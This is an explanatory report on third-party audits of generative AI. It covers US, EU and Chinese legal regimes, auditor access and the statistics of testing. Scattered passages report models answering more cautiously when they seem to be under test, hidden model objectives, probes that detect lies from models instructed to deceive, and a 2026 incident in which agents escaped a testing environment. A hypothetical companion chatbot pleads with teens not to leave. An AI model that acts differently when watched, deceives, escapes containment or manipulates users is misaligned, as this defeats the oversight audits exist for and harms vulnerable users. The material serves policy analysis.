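# Independent audits of deployed generative AI: what they test, who may carry them out, and who can order a system blocked

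## What an independent audit of a generative AI system is

In an independent audit of a generative AI system, an outside party examines the system against stated criteria and signs a conclusion that others can rely on. Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or computer code on request. Chatbots are the best known, but image generators and companion apps, in which the software acts as a friend or partner, are also generative systems. The companies that make these systems test them before and after release. An auditor, unlike the company, has no stake in the result and must state whether the system met the criteria.

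Calls for such checks multiplied in 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), covers only US proposals, including state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals. On September 9 California's governor signed two of the bills. One, CIO Dive reported, sets out how independent verification organisations may assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors.

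*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) found that people use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming", "impact assessment" and "assurance" interchangeably, and warned that they then expect different things from the same exercise. For accountants, the choice of word can also be a legal matter. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit-software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that "assurance" is often a regulated term, so accountants may have to issue the finished document as an "evaluation report". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) deliberately uses "assurance" because "audit" suggests a backward-looking and punitive check. That harsher sense is the useful one when the question is whether a bad result can take a product off the market.

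### Audits and their neighbours

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation, verification and audit. An evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation behind it. Verification confirms whether a single claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, so that outsiders can trust the information or know that the organisation meets a standard.

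If testers send a chatbot 100 messages that hint at suicide and find that 94 of the replies offer a crisis line, they have run an evaluation. For an audit, auditors must also apply a criterion for whether 94 is good enough, which the test does not contain. *Audit Cards* (2025) describes the evaluation as the assessment that testers run during the audit. It may be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), a study of users, or red-teaming.

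Red-teaming means attacking a system to expose bad outputs or weaknesses. Bogen points out that organisations use it both to search for unforeseen harms, which needs a broad mix of testers who are free to choose their approach, and to check a particular safeguard, which may need specialists following a protocol. Neither use establishes whether a system is compliant. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves little about whether the system is safe.

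Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a product, process or management system meets a standard. It is often based on an audit, but many audits end without a certificate, and a certificate for a company's management system does not show that any particular chatbot meets a standard. Government inspectors examine some of the same things, but they act under statute, can usually compel answers, and work for an agency that can begin enforcement. A private auditor has only the access that a law or contract gives it, and it issues an opinion.

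Much of what researchers call an AI audit would not count as one in an older industry. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) takes three conditions for an audit from aviation: the auditor is external and independent, the process is traceable and follows a standard, and the evidence comes from tests at the same level as the fault (a fault of the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft). The paper reviews 58 documents on AI audits that look beyond the model alone. Fewer than half used the word "auditor". Developers of the audited system took part in 46.6% of the audits, and only about a third of the documents described a pass/fail or similarly definite result. The literature search ended in November 2024, so commercial practice may have changed since, but a company's announcement that its chatbot has been "audited" still means little unless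 readers know who audited it and against what standard.

### Who does the checking, and who vouches for the checker

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, classifies reviewers by how independent they are of the developer. First-party evaluation is done in-house, second-party evaluation by outsiders under contract, and third-party evaluation by people independent of the company, who bring a wider range of expertise and have no conflict of interest. Read strictly, this definition would make many commercial audits second-party, because the company being audited hires and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues would let third-party auditors take that company's money under safeguards such as disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods between jobs, although they also call for an urgent search for other ways to fund audits. Financial auditing already uses this looser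 definition, since companies pay the firms that audit their accounts.

The three usual ways to vouch for an auditor are accreditation, registration and licensing. Accreditation proves the most. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as an assessment of whether an organisation can test, inspect or certify competently, impartially and consistently, and says the AI market is too young to benefit fully from it. Registration puts an auditor's name on an official list. In British professional registration, an authority first assesses the person's skills. In California, an auditor supplies specified information, pays an annual fee and receives a registration number, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A licence is legal permission to practise, like the one California's accountancy board grants to accountants. From 2029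 California will forbid unregistered people to sell the audits its law covers, so registration there will have some of the force of a licence.

### The same model, two audits

A model is the trained network, and a system is the product that a company builds on it, including its instructions, filters, memory, tools and interface. Two companies can build different systems on the same language model. For example, a software firm might connect it to a code repository and a command line and sell it as a coding tool, while another firm might give it a name, a warm personality and a memory of past chats and sell it as a companion.

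An auditor of the coding tool would ask whether it writes insecure code, deletes files it should leave alone or leaks passwords. For a lonely fifteen-year-old using the companion, the auditor has to find out instead whether the character discourages the user from logging off, how it responds to talk of self-harm, and who else can read the chats. Both products use the same network, but a clean result for one is no evidence that the other is safe. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has also been audited, so both product audits would depend on an audit of the shared network.

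Davis and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the common mistake of judging a part as if it were the whole. They cite a 2025 count by Rismani and others in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. One study that Davis and colleagues reviewed set out to audit systems for classifying melanoma but reported only model-level figures such as sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test catches. As a warning from aviation, they cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. Primary causes of the crashes lay in how the software, aircraft and pilot training interacted.

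### Why generative systems are hard to audit

A program that approves or rejects loans has two possible outputs, so an auditor can count the approvals and rejections. A chatbot can produce any text in response to any prompt, so the auditor must choose which of the countless possible exchanges to sample and decide, reply by reply, what counts as a failure. CDT calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors intend, and adds that it is hard to foresee how people will use a system after its release.

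Sampling is also less reliable because most generative systems generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a safe reply one time and a dangerous one the next. Suppose a chatbot goes badly wrong in one conversation in 1,000. An auditor who runs 1,000 independent test conversations has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of seeing no failure. If the public holds a million conversations a day with the same chatbot, about a thousand of them go badly wrong.

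A deployed system can also change during or after an audit. An operator can rewrite the instructions, adjust a filter or swap the underlying model overnight, and users may never hear of it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". They want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions no longer do.

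Some harms do not appear in any single reply. Brundage and colleagues include emotional dependence among several risks they class as "emergent social phenomena", because these risks arise from the interaction between person and machine. Software that says "I missed you" once does no harm, but it may do harm if it remembers every previous conversation and says this on two hundred evenings. A test that sends one message and scores one answer cannot detect the difference.

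A newer difficulty is that testing a model can change its behaviour. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, Scientific American, September 2026) describes an experiment at the nonprofit lab Transluce in which researchers kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously, though the average effects were small. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the shift harder to detect.

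### From law to action: one chatbot's audit

Tobin is an imaginary companion chatbot. A large app company runs it on a model licensed from another firm and offers it to adults and teenagers in California.

The audit starts from an obligation. This could be a contract, if an insurer or a business customer insisted on one. For Tobin it is a statute, Adam's Law, which California enacted in September 2026 to protect children who use companion chatbots. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) also supplies the criteria. Among other things, the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from claiming to be human, expressing romantic interest in a child, discouraging a child from taking breaks, or using flattery "disproportionate to the context". An auditor can turn the first of these into a test fairly easily. Disproportionate flattery is harder to test because someone has to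 decide how much is too much. Bogen advises evaluators to set such thresholds before they test.

Next the operator needs a qualified auditor, which in California will mean a registered one, and the auditor needs access. With black-box access, the weakest kind, the auditor can only type messages and read replies, as any customer could. Adam's Law entitles the auditor to all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit, although the operator may require the auditor to read it on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", because a million files can be as useless as none.

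The auditor then writes a set of teenage characters and has them talk to Tobin, some for ten minutes and others over several simulated weeks. The auditor runs these tests first with memory of past chats off, the default for children under Adam's Law, and then with it on, as a parent may allow. Suppose Tobin behaves well in every short chat, but in the long ones with memory on, it begins to plead with the user not to leave.

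The auditor now has to reach a conclusion and sign a document. The Californian registry law requires a signed and dated statement that the audit followed that law's rules. The report under Adam's Law must describe whether the operator has set up and adhered to policies and practices for compliance, and explain any material deviation. Its main subject is therefore the company's conduct, and Tobin's behaviour is evidence of that conduct. A careless auditor could give a favourable report to an operator that has excellent procedures but whose chatbot pleads with users. A good auditor would compare the long conversations with the rule about breaks and report the discrepancy.

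The auditor gives the report to the operator. According to the text on GovBuddy, the operator then writes a summary for the state's Attorney General and a shorter one for the public, and the Attorney General may obtain the report itself only "for cause". The first official to learn about Tobin therefore does so from the operator's own summary, which an officer attests is accurate.

The auditor's finding does not itself stop the system, so Tobin will keep pleading until the operator changes it or a court orders a change. The Attorney General can sue for an injunction, a court order that could require the operator to stop or change what it is doing. A child whom a violation has actually harmed, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also seek one.

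### Three questions and a proposal

Tobin's case raises three questions that people often confuse: what the auditor examined (the model, the product or the company's procedures, and in which version), who is fit to examine it, and who may act on the result. Skill in testing does not give someone the authority to act on the findings. An excellent tester may have no more legal power over Tobin than any other member of the public, and the official who can go to court may never have run a test.

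Under a bolder arrangement, an accredited auditor that found a serious enough breach could itself require the operator to suspend the system, for a fixed time or until a repair passed a new test. In Tobin's case, the signed conclusion would take effect as an order, without a summary to the Attorney General or a wait for a judge. That speed matters a good deal when findings become outdated within weeks and the users at risk are children. But an auditor's mistake would take a lawful product away from everyone who uses it, on the judgement of a private firm that the operator may well have chosen and paid. Brundage and colleagues would instead give the power to punish to an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and they present auditing as a complement to regulation, not a substitute for it.

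## Laws that require an audit: who is audited, when and against what

Auditors need access from the company they audit, and few companies are legally required to give it. Illinois will require outside audits of the developers of the largest models from 2028. California will require them for companion chatbots that children use, with the first due by January 2029. In the European Union, a law written for social networks and search engines also covers some chatbots. China requires an assessment before a generative service opens to the public, but the provider may carry it out itself.

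The two California laws covered in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) concern who carries out audits. The duty to hire an auditor comes from other statutes.

### Illinois: the largest developers, against their own plans

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York already imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and that Illinois went significantly further by requiring them to hire an independent auditor every year.

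The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers very few companies. To count as a "large frontier developer", a company must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act does not cover a company that only builds a product on someone else's model. The operator of Tobin, the imaginary companion chatbot, would therefore not need an audit under the act, although the firm that licensed the model to it might.

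According to WSGR Data Advisor, most of the Illinois law's provisions take effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement follows on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. From January 1, 2027, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency before it operates a frontier model in Illinois. Once the audit requirement applies, a developer that releases three new models in a year still needs only one audit that year, and a major change to a model does not bring the next audit forward. A year between audits is a long time if, as Brundage and colleagues warn, an audit's conclusion can become misleading within weeks.

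The auditor checks compliance with the act's section on frontier AI frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). A framework is the developer's written plan for managing catastrophic risk, and the act lists ten subjects it must address. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the security of the model's weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

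The developer sets the thresholds itself, so the audit largely tests whether a company follows its own plan, and a company that closely follows a weak plan could earn a clean report. This design is reasonably defensible, because legislators would struggle to write capability thresholds that stayed sensible for even a year, and the plan is public, so critics can attack a weak one. The developer must also publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to the plan. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor can compare the company's public statements with its internal records. The required audit does not cover the duty to report safety incidents or the protections for whistleblowers, which are in other sections of the act.

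In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and disclose the methods used, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign to certify the results.

Illinois requires the developer to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and to send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. The two state offices can request access to the report, but the act entitles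 them only to a redacted version. The act nevertheless exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" those offices from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that the drafters expected the offices to obtain some.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer commits a violation if it skips the audit or breaks its own framework. A bad audit report is not itself a violation, but it could be the best evidence that the developer broke its framework. For a developer that only just qualifies, the maximum first penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so it will probably worry more about a critical report being published than about the fine.

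The act also lets a developer declare that it will follow federal rules instead, if the state agency has designated those rules as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must include independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones.

### California: companion chatbots open to children

Adam's Law applies based on the product and its users, regardless of the model's size. In *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate press release issued before the governor signed the law, the three legislators who wrote the bill say they named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025 "after coaching by ChatGPT". The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4.

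An operator must be audited if it offers a companion chatbot in California and admits users under 18. It can avoid the audit by excluding those users, but must then follow the act's rules for determining a user's age and publish a description of how it does so. The act exempts chatbots that a university offers only for education or that an employer offers only to its staff.

Until January 1, 2032, a second and much larger exemption covers any operator with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up whose only product is a companion popular with fourteen-year-olds can therefore grow for years without an audit, though from July 2027 it must still assess risks and maintain a crisis protocol. Unlike the Illinois threshold, California's does not mention affiliates, so a small subsidiary of a very large group may be able to argue that it is exempt too. Tobin's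 operator is a large app company, so it is presumably above the threshold.

The operator must have its first audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first makes the chatbot public if that is later. A chatbot that launches in 2027 can therefore run without an audit until the end of 2028. After the first audit, the operator must have one every two years. It must also commission an audit before it releases a substantial modification (an update that materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs) if its risk assessment shows an increased risk to children.

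This last trigger is the best feature of the schedule because it ties the audit to a change in the product. Its weakness is that the operator writes the risk assessment. If Tobin's operator decides that a longer memory makes the character no riskier, the new version is released without an audit, and an auditor may not review that decision until the next two-yearly audit. The operator may also use one audit for a set of "comparable" chatbots, a term the act does not define. This saves a good deal of money for a company with dozens of characters running on the same software, but those characters may behave quite differently with a lonely teenager.

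Californian auditors check compliance with the act itself, not just with a company's own plan. The act sets rules for how the chatbot may behave and lists four "covered harms" that a child might suffer from using it: foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy, and unlawful discrimination. It also forbids operators to sell personal information that a child reveals to the chatbot or use it to target advertising at the child. The auditor's report must describe the operator's safeguards against covered harms and document the tests of whether those safeguards work.

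California requires less disclosure than Illinois. As in Tobin's case, the Attorney General receives only the operator's own summary, although the press release promised audits "with findings submitted to the California Attorney General". Under the text that GovBuddy reproduces, the operator has 30 business days to send the summary, and the officer who vouches for it does not do so under penalty of perjury. The public version is due within 90 days, but the public gets no copy of the report, not even a redacted one. If the Attorney General has cause to ask for the full report, the operator has another 30 business days to deliver it and may redact trade secrets and private details about individuals. The Attorney General must keep the report confidential but may use it to enforce the law.

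The penalties could be far heavier. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a negligent violation affected 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million. The penalty for a missed audit is less clear, because the act does not explain how to count the children affected. Families cannot sue over a missed audit, because they can sue only for harm from breaches of the crisis, default-setting and chatbot-behaviour rules and a few related safeguards.

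### Two versions of the same section

Adam's Law contains two versions of section 21814, which sets out the audit duty. The Legislature passed the act before it was certain that AB 1405, the bill to create the auditor registry, would also become law. The drafters therefore wrote a longer version with its own rules for auditors, in case AB 1405 failed, and a shorter version that leaves most of those rules to AB 1405.

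The shorter version applies only if AB 1405 is "chaptered", meaning the Secretary of State has filed it as law, and takes effect on or before January 1, 2027. CalMatters records that the Secretary of State chaptered it on September 9, 2026. California statutes normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, so AB 1405 meets the deadline and the shorter version is the law.

A statute can take effect before all of its duties apply, so AB 1405 can be in effect by the deadline even though its main duties begin only in 2029. The contrary reading has an absurd result, because AB 1405 would be chaptered but not in effect by the deadline, neither version's conditions would be met, and the audit duty would disappear.

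Without the longer version, the lead auditor no longer has to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The report no longer has to list the people who worked on the audit, its methodology, or the auditor's conflicts of interest and procedures for managing them. The rules on the auditor's independence and competence are also gone, including an explicit ban on making the fee depend on the result. The official digest at the head of the act still mentions the perjury signature, so anyone who reads only the digest will wrongly think the act requires it.

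AB 1405 fills part of the gap. It has its own independence and competence rules, and it requires the auditor to report the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any material gaps in access. The requirement to report access gaps improves on both versions of section 21814. However, the signed statement that AB 1405 requires is a weaker guarantee than the lost certification in the longer version. The lead auditor could have faced criminal liability for a false certification, whereas a breach of AB 1405 is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority.

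The first audits under Adam's Law may be the least regulated. The law requires existing chatbots to have had their first audit by January 1, 2029, the same day registration becomes compulsory for auditors under AB 1405, whose rules bind registered auditors. Unless California opens the registry early, an operator could hire an unregistered firm in 2028, and neither the deleted rules nor the registry's rules would apply to that firm. Adam's Law still defines a child safety audit as the work of an "independent third-party auditor", but the version that operates does not define independence.

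### A bill for evaluators inside the company

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote Adam's Law, proposed a different model of oversight in the *ASSURE Act* (AB 1), introduced on December 7, 2026. The bill would strengthen SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. Its strictest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. A fast-growing laboratory with little revenue could therefore be covered by this bill but not by the Illinois act.

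Under the bill, developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. The state would assign evaluators to work inside the large companies, whereas Illinois lets developers choose their own auditor for a yearly examination. Evaluators already on site could examine a model when it changes instead of waiting for the next yearly audit. But the bill still concerns catastrophic risk, so it would do little for a teenager who gets messages from Tobin begging them to stay online.

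AB 1 is a newly introduced bill, not yet law. Attorney General Rob Bonta has called it "vitally needed" (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026), and the Assembly's Speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill but expects its technical problems to need fixing, so its details may well change. A companion bill, SB 27, would require independently verified monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power between risk mitigation, research and customers.

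Congress could override both bills. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December. If it passed as written, it might also override the Illinois audits, since they concern model developers. Adam's Law would be more likely to survive because it regulates a product in use.

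### The European Union: big platforms and voluntary commitments

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires some online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. It applies to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them as "very large". The definitions do not mention chatbots, so a chatbot comes under the article in one of two ways.

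A chatbot may be part of a service that the Commission has already designated, as Grok is part of the social network X. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the network. Alternatively, a chatbot may itself count as a search engine. OpenAI reported an average of about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. But the audit duty also depends on a designation, which the Commission was still considering in early 2026.

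Article 37 would not apply to Tobin even if it had a hundred million European users, because it does not search the web or publish its users' content publicly. A companion app on which users publish characters for strangers to talk to might count as a platform, but it would still need 45 million users for Article 37 to apply.

The audit covers the company's duties under the act and any commitments it has made under the act's codes of conduct. For AI features, the central duty is to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, minors and mental well-being. Auditors must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", which is a clearer verdict than either American law requires. Unless the opinion is "positive", they must recommend specific measures and a timetable, and the company has a month to adopt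 the measures or justify refusing. The Commission and the national regulator receive the report, and the company must publish it within three months, with confidential passages removed.

The EU covers the models underlying generative AI systems through the AI Act and a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter promises to have qualified outside evaluators test such a model, in addition to its own tests. The developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if the developer has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The evaluators' reports go to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may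 see only a summary.

This is evaluation rather than an audit, because the code does not require the outsiders to sign an opinion on whether the company has complied. The code lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Harmful manipulation here means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, which is very different from a chatbot pleading with a child.

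### China: a numerical pass mark before release

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for any public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most general chatbots. The provider must also register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The provider must complete the assessment before the public launch, whereas an American developer or operator may serve millions of people before its first audit.

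China's criteria come from a technical document that its cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 and that became the basis of a national standard in November 2025. The document lists 31 risks in five groups: content contrary to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, violations of other people's rights, and unreliability in specialised uses such as medicine. The provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, tests the system on at least 1,000 of them, and needs acceptable answers to 90% of those.

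Two further tests measure how often the system refuses to answer. In the first, the provider asks at least 300 questions that the system should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. In the second, the provider asks at least 300 harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as Chinese history or religion, and the system may refuse no more than 5%. Without the second test, a chatbot could pass the first by refusing everything. Reviewers also read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

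This is the only regime described here that sets a numerical pass mark. A system can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, even if they all concern the same risk. If the provider wrote the questions, the score also depends on how hard it made them. The provider may hire a third party to carry out the assessment or do it itself. If it does it itself, its legal representative and two other responsible managers sign the report, and the result is an officially supervised self-assessment rather than an independent audit. The report goes to the regulator, which can run its own tests, and the public sees only the list of registered services.

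### Which harms the laws reach

New York City requires bias audits only for automated hiring tools. Among the regimes for generative systems, Adam's Law has the most direct rules on manipulation and requires an outside auditor, but it protects only children. Copyright gets the least attention. European auditors consider copyright infringement as one kind of illegal content on a platform, and the EU code's separate copyright chapter requires no outside evaluation. Only the Chinese assessment tests for infringement directly, and the provider may conduct that assessment itself.

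| Regime | Outside examiner | Manipulation | Bias | Privacy | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Required yearly from 2028 | No | No | No | No |
| California, Adam's Law | Required by 2029, then every two years | Yes, of children | Unlawful discrimination against children | Yes, for children | No |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Required yearly for designated services | Partly, through risks to minors and well-being | Partly, as a risk to fundamental rights | Partly, as a risk to fundamental rights | Partly, as illegal content |
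| EU, Code of Practice | Promised by signatories, with exceptions | Only at large scale or of powerful people | Not a named risk | Not a named risk | Separate chapter, no outside evaluation |
| China, pre-release assessment | Optional | Indirectly, through harm to mental health | Yes | Yes | Yes |

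## How much access and testing a conclusion needs

The access and testing an audit needs depend on the conclusion the auditor means to sign. An auditor with only an ordinary account can prove that Tobin pleads with users not to leave by recording one conversation in which it does. The auditor needs far more evidence, and perhaps evidence of a different kind, to conclude that Tobin pleads in fewer than one conversation in 10,000.

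### What each kind of access can support

Black-box access suits claims about how a system responds to particular inputs. An auditor with enough replies can estimate how often Tobin offers a crisis line or claims to be human, but can't tell why. Companies have reasons to be wary of giving even this much access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that outsiders have used it to reverse-engineer features of a model, extract its training data and break through its safeguards.

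An auditor can learn more with access to a language model's internal scores than from its replies alone. These scores are the probabilities the model gives every possible next word before it picks one. Suppose the word that begins a dangerous reply has a probability of 4% in one version of Tobin and 0.001% in another. A handful of sampled replies would probably look the same for both versions, but an auditor who could read the scores would see the difference at once.

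An auditor who has the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can run a private copy of the model and examine its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. This helps the auditor check claims about abilities or goals that ordinary replies do not reveal. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team limited to ordinary requests did not. The weights do not help the auditor check claims about the rest of the product, because they do not include Tobin's instructions, filters and memory.

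An auditor needs the training data to claim that a model never learned from a particular novel or patient file. Outputs that closely reproduce the material can prove that it was in the training data, but a failed attempt to extract it does not prove that it was absent.

Auditors can use logs of real use to support claims about actual users, such as how many teenagers are still talking to Tobin at two in the morning. The logs also contain many private conversations, so an auditor may have to accept a stripped-down sample or send queries for the operator to run, and then trust the operator to have done it properly.

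To check claims about a company's conduct, auditors need to see documents, which Adam's Law entitles them to do, and talk to staff. A written policy may require a safety review before every update, but auditors may need to ask the engineer who released the last update whether one took place. Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors records of how a company divides its computing power and makes safety decisions. To protect secrets, they suggest that only part of the audit team read the most sensitive papers, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or that AI software summarise what the company cannot share. Auditors relying on the summaries would not see the evidence itself, and the software would also need checking.

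Outside investigators may get only limited access even after a serious incident. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not test whether it would repeat the behaviour. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

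### When more data can replace deeper access

Companies resist giving auditors deep access, so it matters whether more testing can make up for the lack of it. Goyal and colleagues set out to measure how much more testing that would take. In place of a human auditor, they used a probe, a small neural network trained to answer one audit question from the information it receives. They varied three resources: access to the model, from its output alone inward through its hidden layers; data, meaning the number of queries; and compute, measured by the size of the probe.

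The researchers trained and scored the probe at each combination of resources, then drew lines through the combinations that scored equally well, like contour lines on a map. If one line joins "deep access, few queries" to "shallow access, many queries", an auditor can trade one for the other. If extra queries leave the score unchanged, more testing can't make up for limited access. Only researchers who already know the right answers can draw these lines, so they are more useful to people writing audit rules than to an auditor during an audit. The scores are a minimum, because a better probe might score higher with the same resources.

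One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, which can range from 0 to 1. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two categories, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them needs little else to estimate it.

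The result was very different when the developer cheated by sometimes returning a model's response to a different input from the one the probe had sent. Goyal and colleagues call this manipulation, though it doesn't involve manipulating users. They scored the probe by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen swapped response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however much data or compute it had. On average, access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More data helped only up to about 100 queries per model.

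The researchers tested lie detection on four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, using transcripts in which the model either answered honestly or had instructions to deceive. The probe averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average, so an auditor negotiating with a company should insist on access to one layer and could give up the others with little effect on the results.

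How well more data could substitute for access also varied by model. With the reply text alone, scores ranged from 0.78 on Mistral's model to 0.91 on Google's Gemma, and on Mistral's model more data could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. A legal minimum for access that works for one company's model could therefore be too strict or too lax for another's.

The researchers then tested the probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. Even with full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie it was close to chance. Training on more transcripts often made the result slightly worse, probably because the probe had learned features specific to one kind of lie. This is a serious problem for real audits, because auditors cannot get labelled examples of lies that a deployed chatbot has not yet told.

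A statute should not adopt the experiments' exact figures for how much testing can replace access. The fairness and cheating experiments used toy classifiers with five inputs each, and none of the experiments measured the value of training data, usage logs or interviews. It is still plausible that more testing can replace access when the claim is about average outputs, but is a poor substitute when somebody may be faking the outputs.

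### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Even when an auditor needs only outputs, testing for rare failures takes a great many of them. If a chatbot fails in a share *p* of its conversations, the chance that *n* independent tests find no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When they find none, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

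After 3,000 tests without a failure, the auditor can rule out failure rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the public holds 100 million conversations with the chatbot, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure.

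A single failure in the 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.16%. If the operator fixes the fault and the auditor reruns the prompt that exposed it, a clean result is evidence about that prompt only. The repaired chatbot is a new version, so strictly speaking the count of clean tests starts again from zero.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If an auditor writes 30 prompts and rewords each 100 times, the results may be closer to 30 pieces of evidence than to 3,000.

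Testing takes many more messages when a failure appears only in long conversations. Tobin began to plead only in conversations that ran over several simulated weeks. If each test covers 200 evenings with 20 messages an evening, 3,000 tests take 12 million messages. An auditor who can run only 60 such tests, and finds no failures, can rule out only failure rates above about 5%. An honest auditor would report that figure, even after also running 100,000 short chats without finding a failure.

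### Why test prompts may not represent real use

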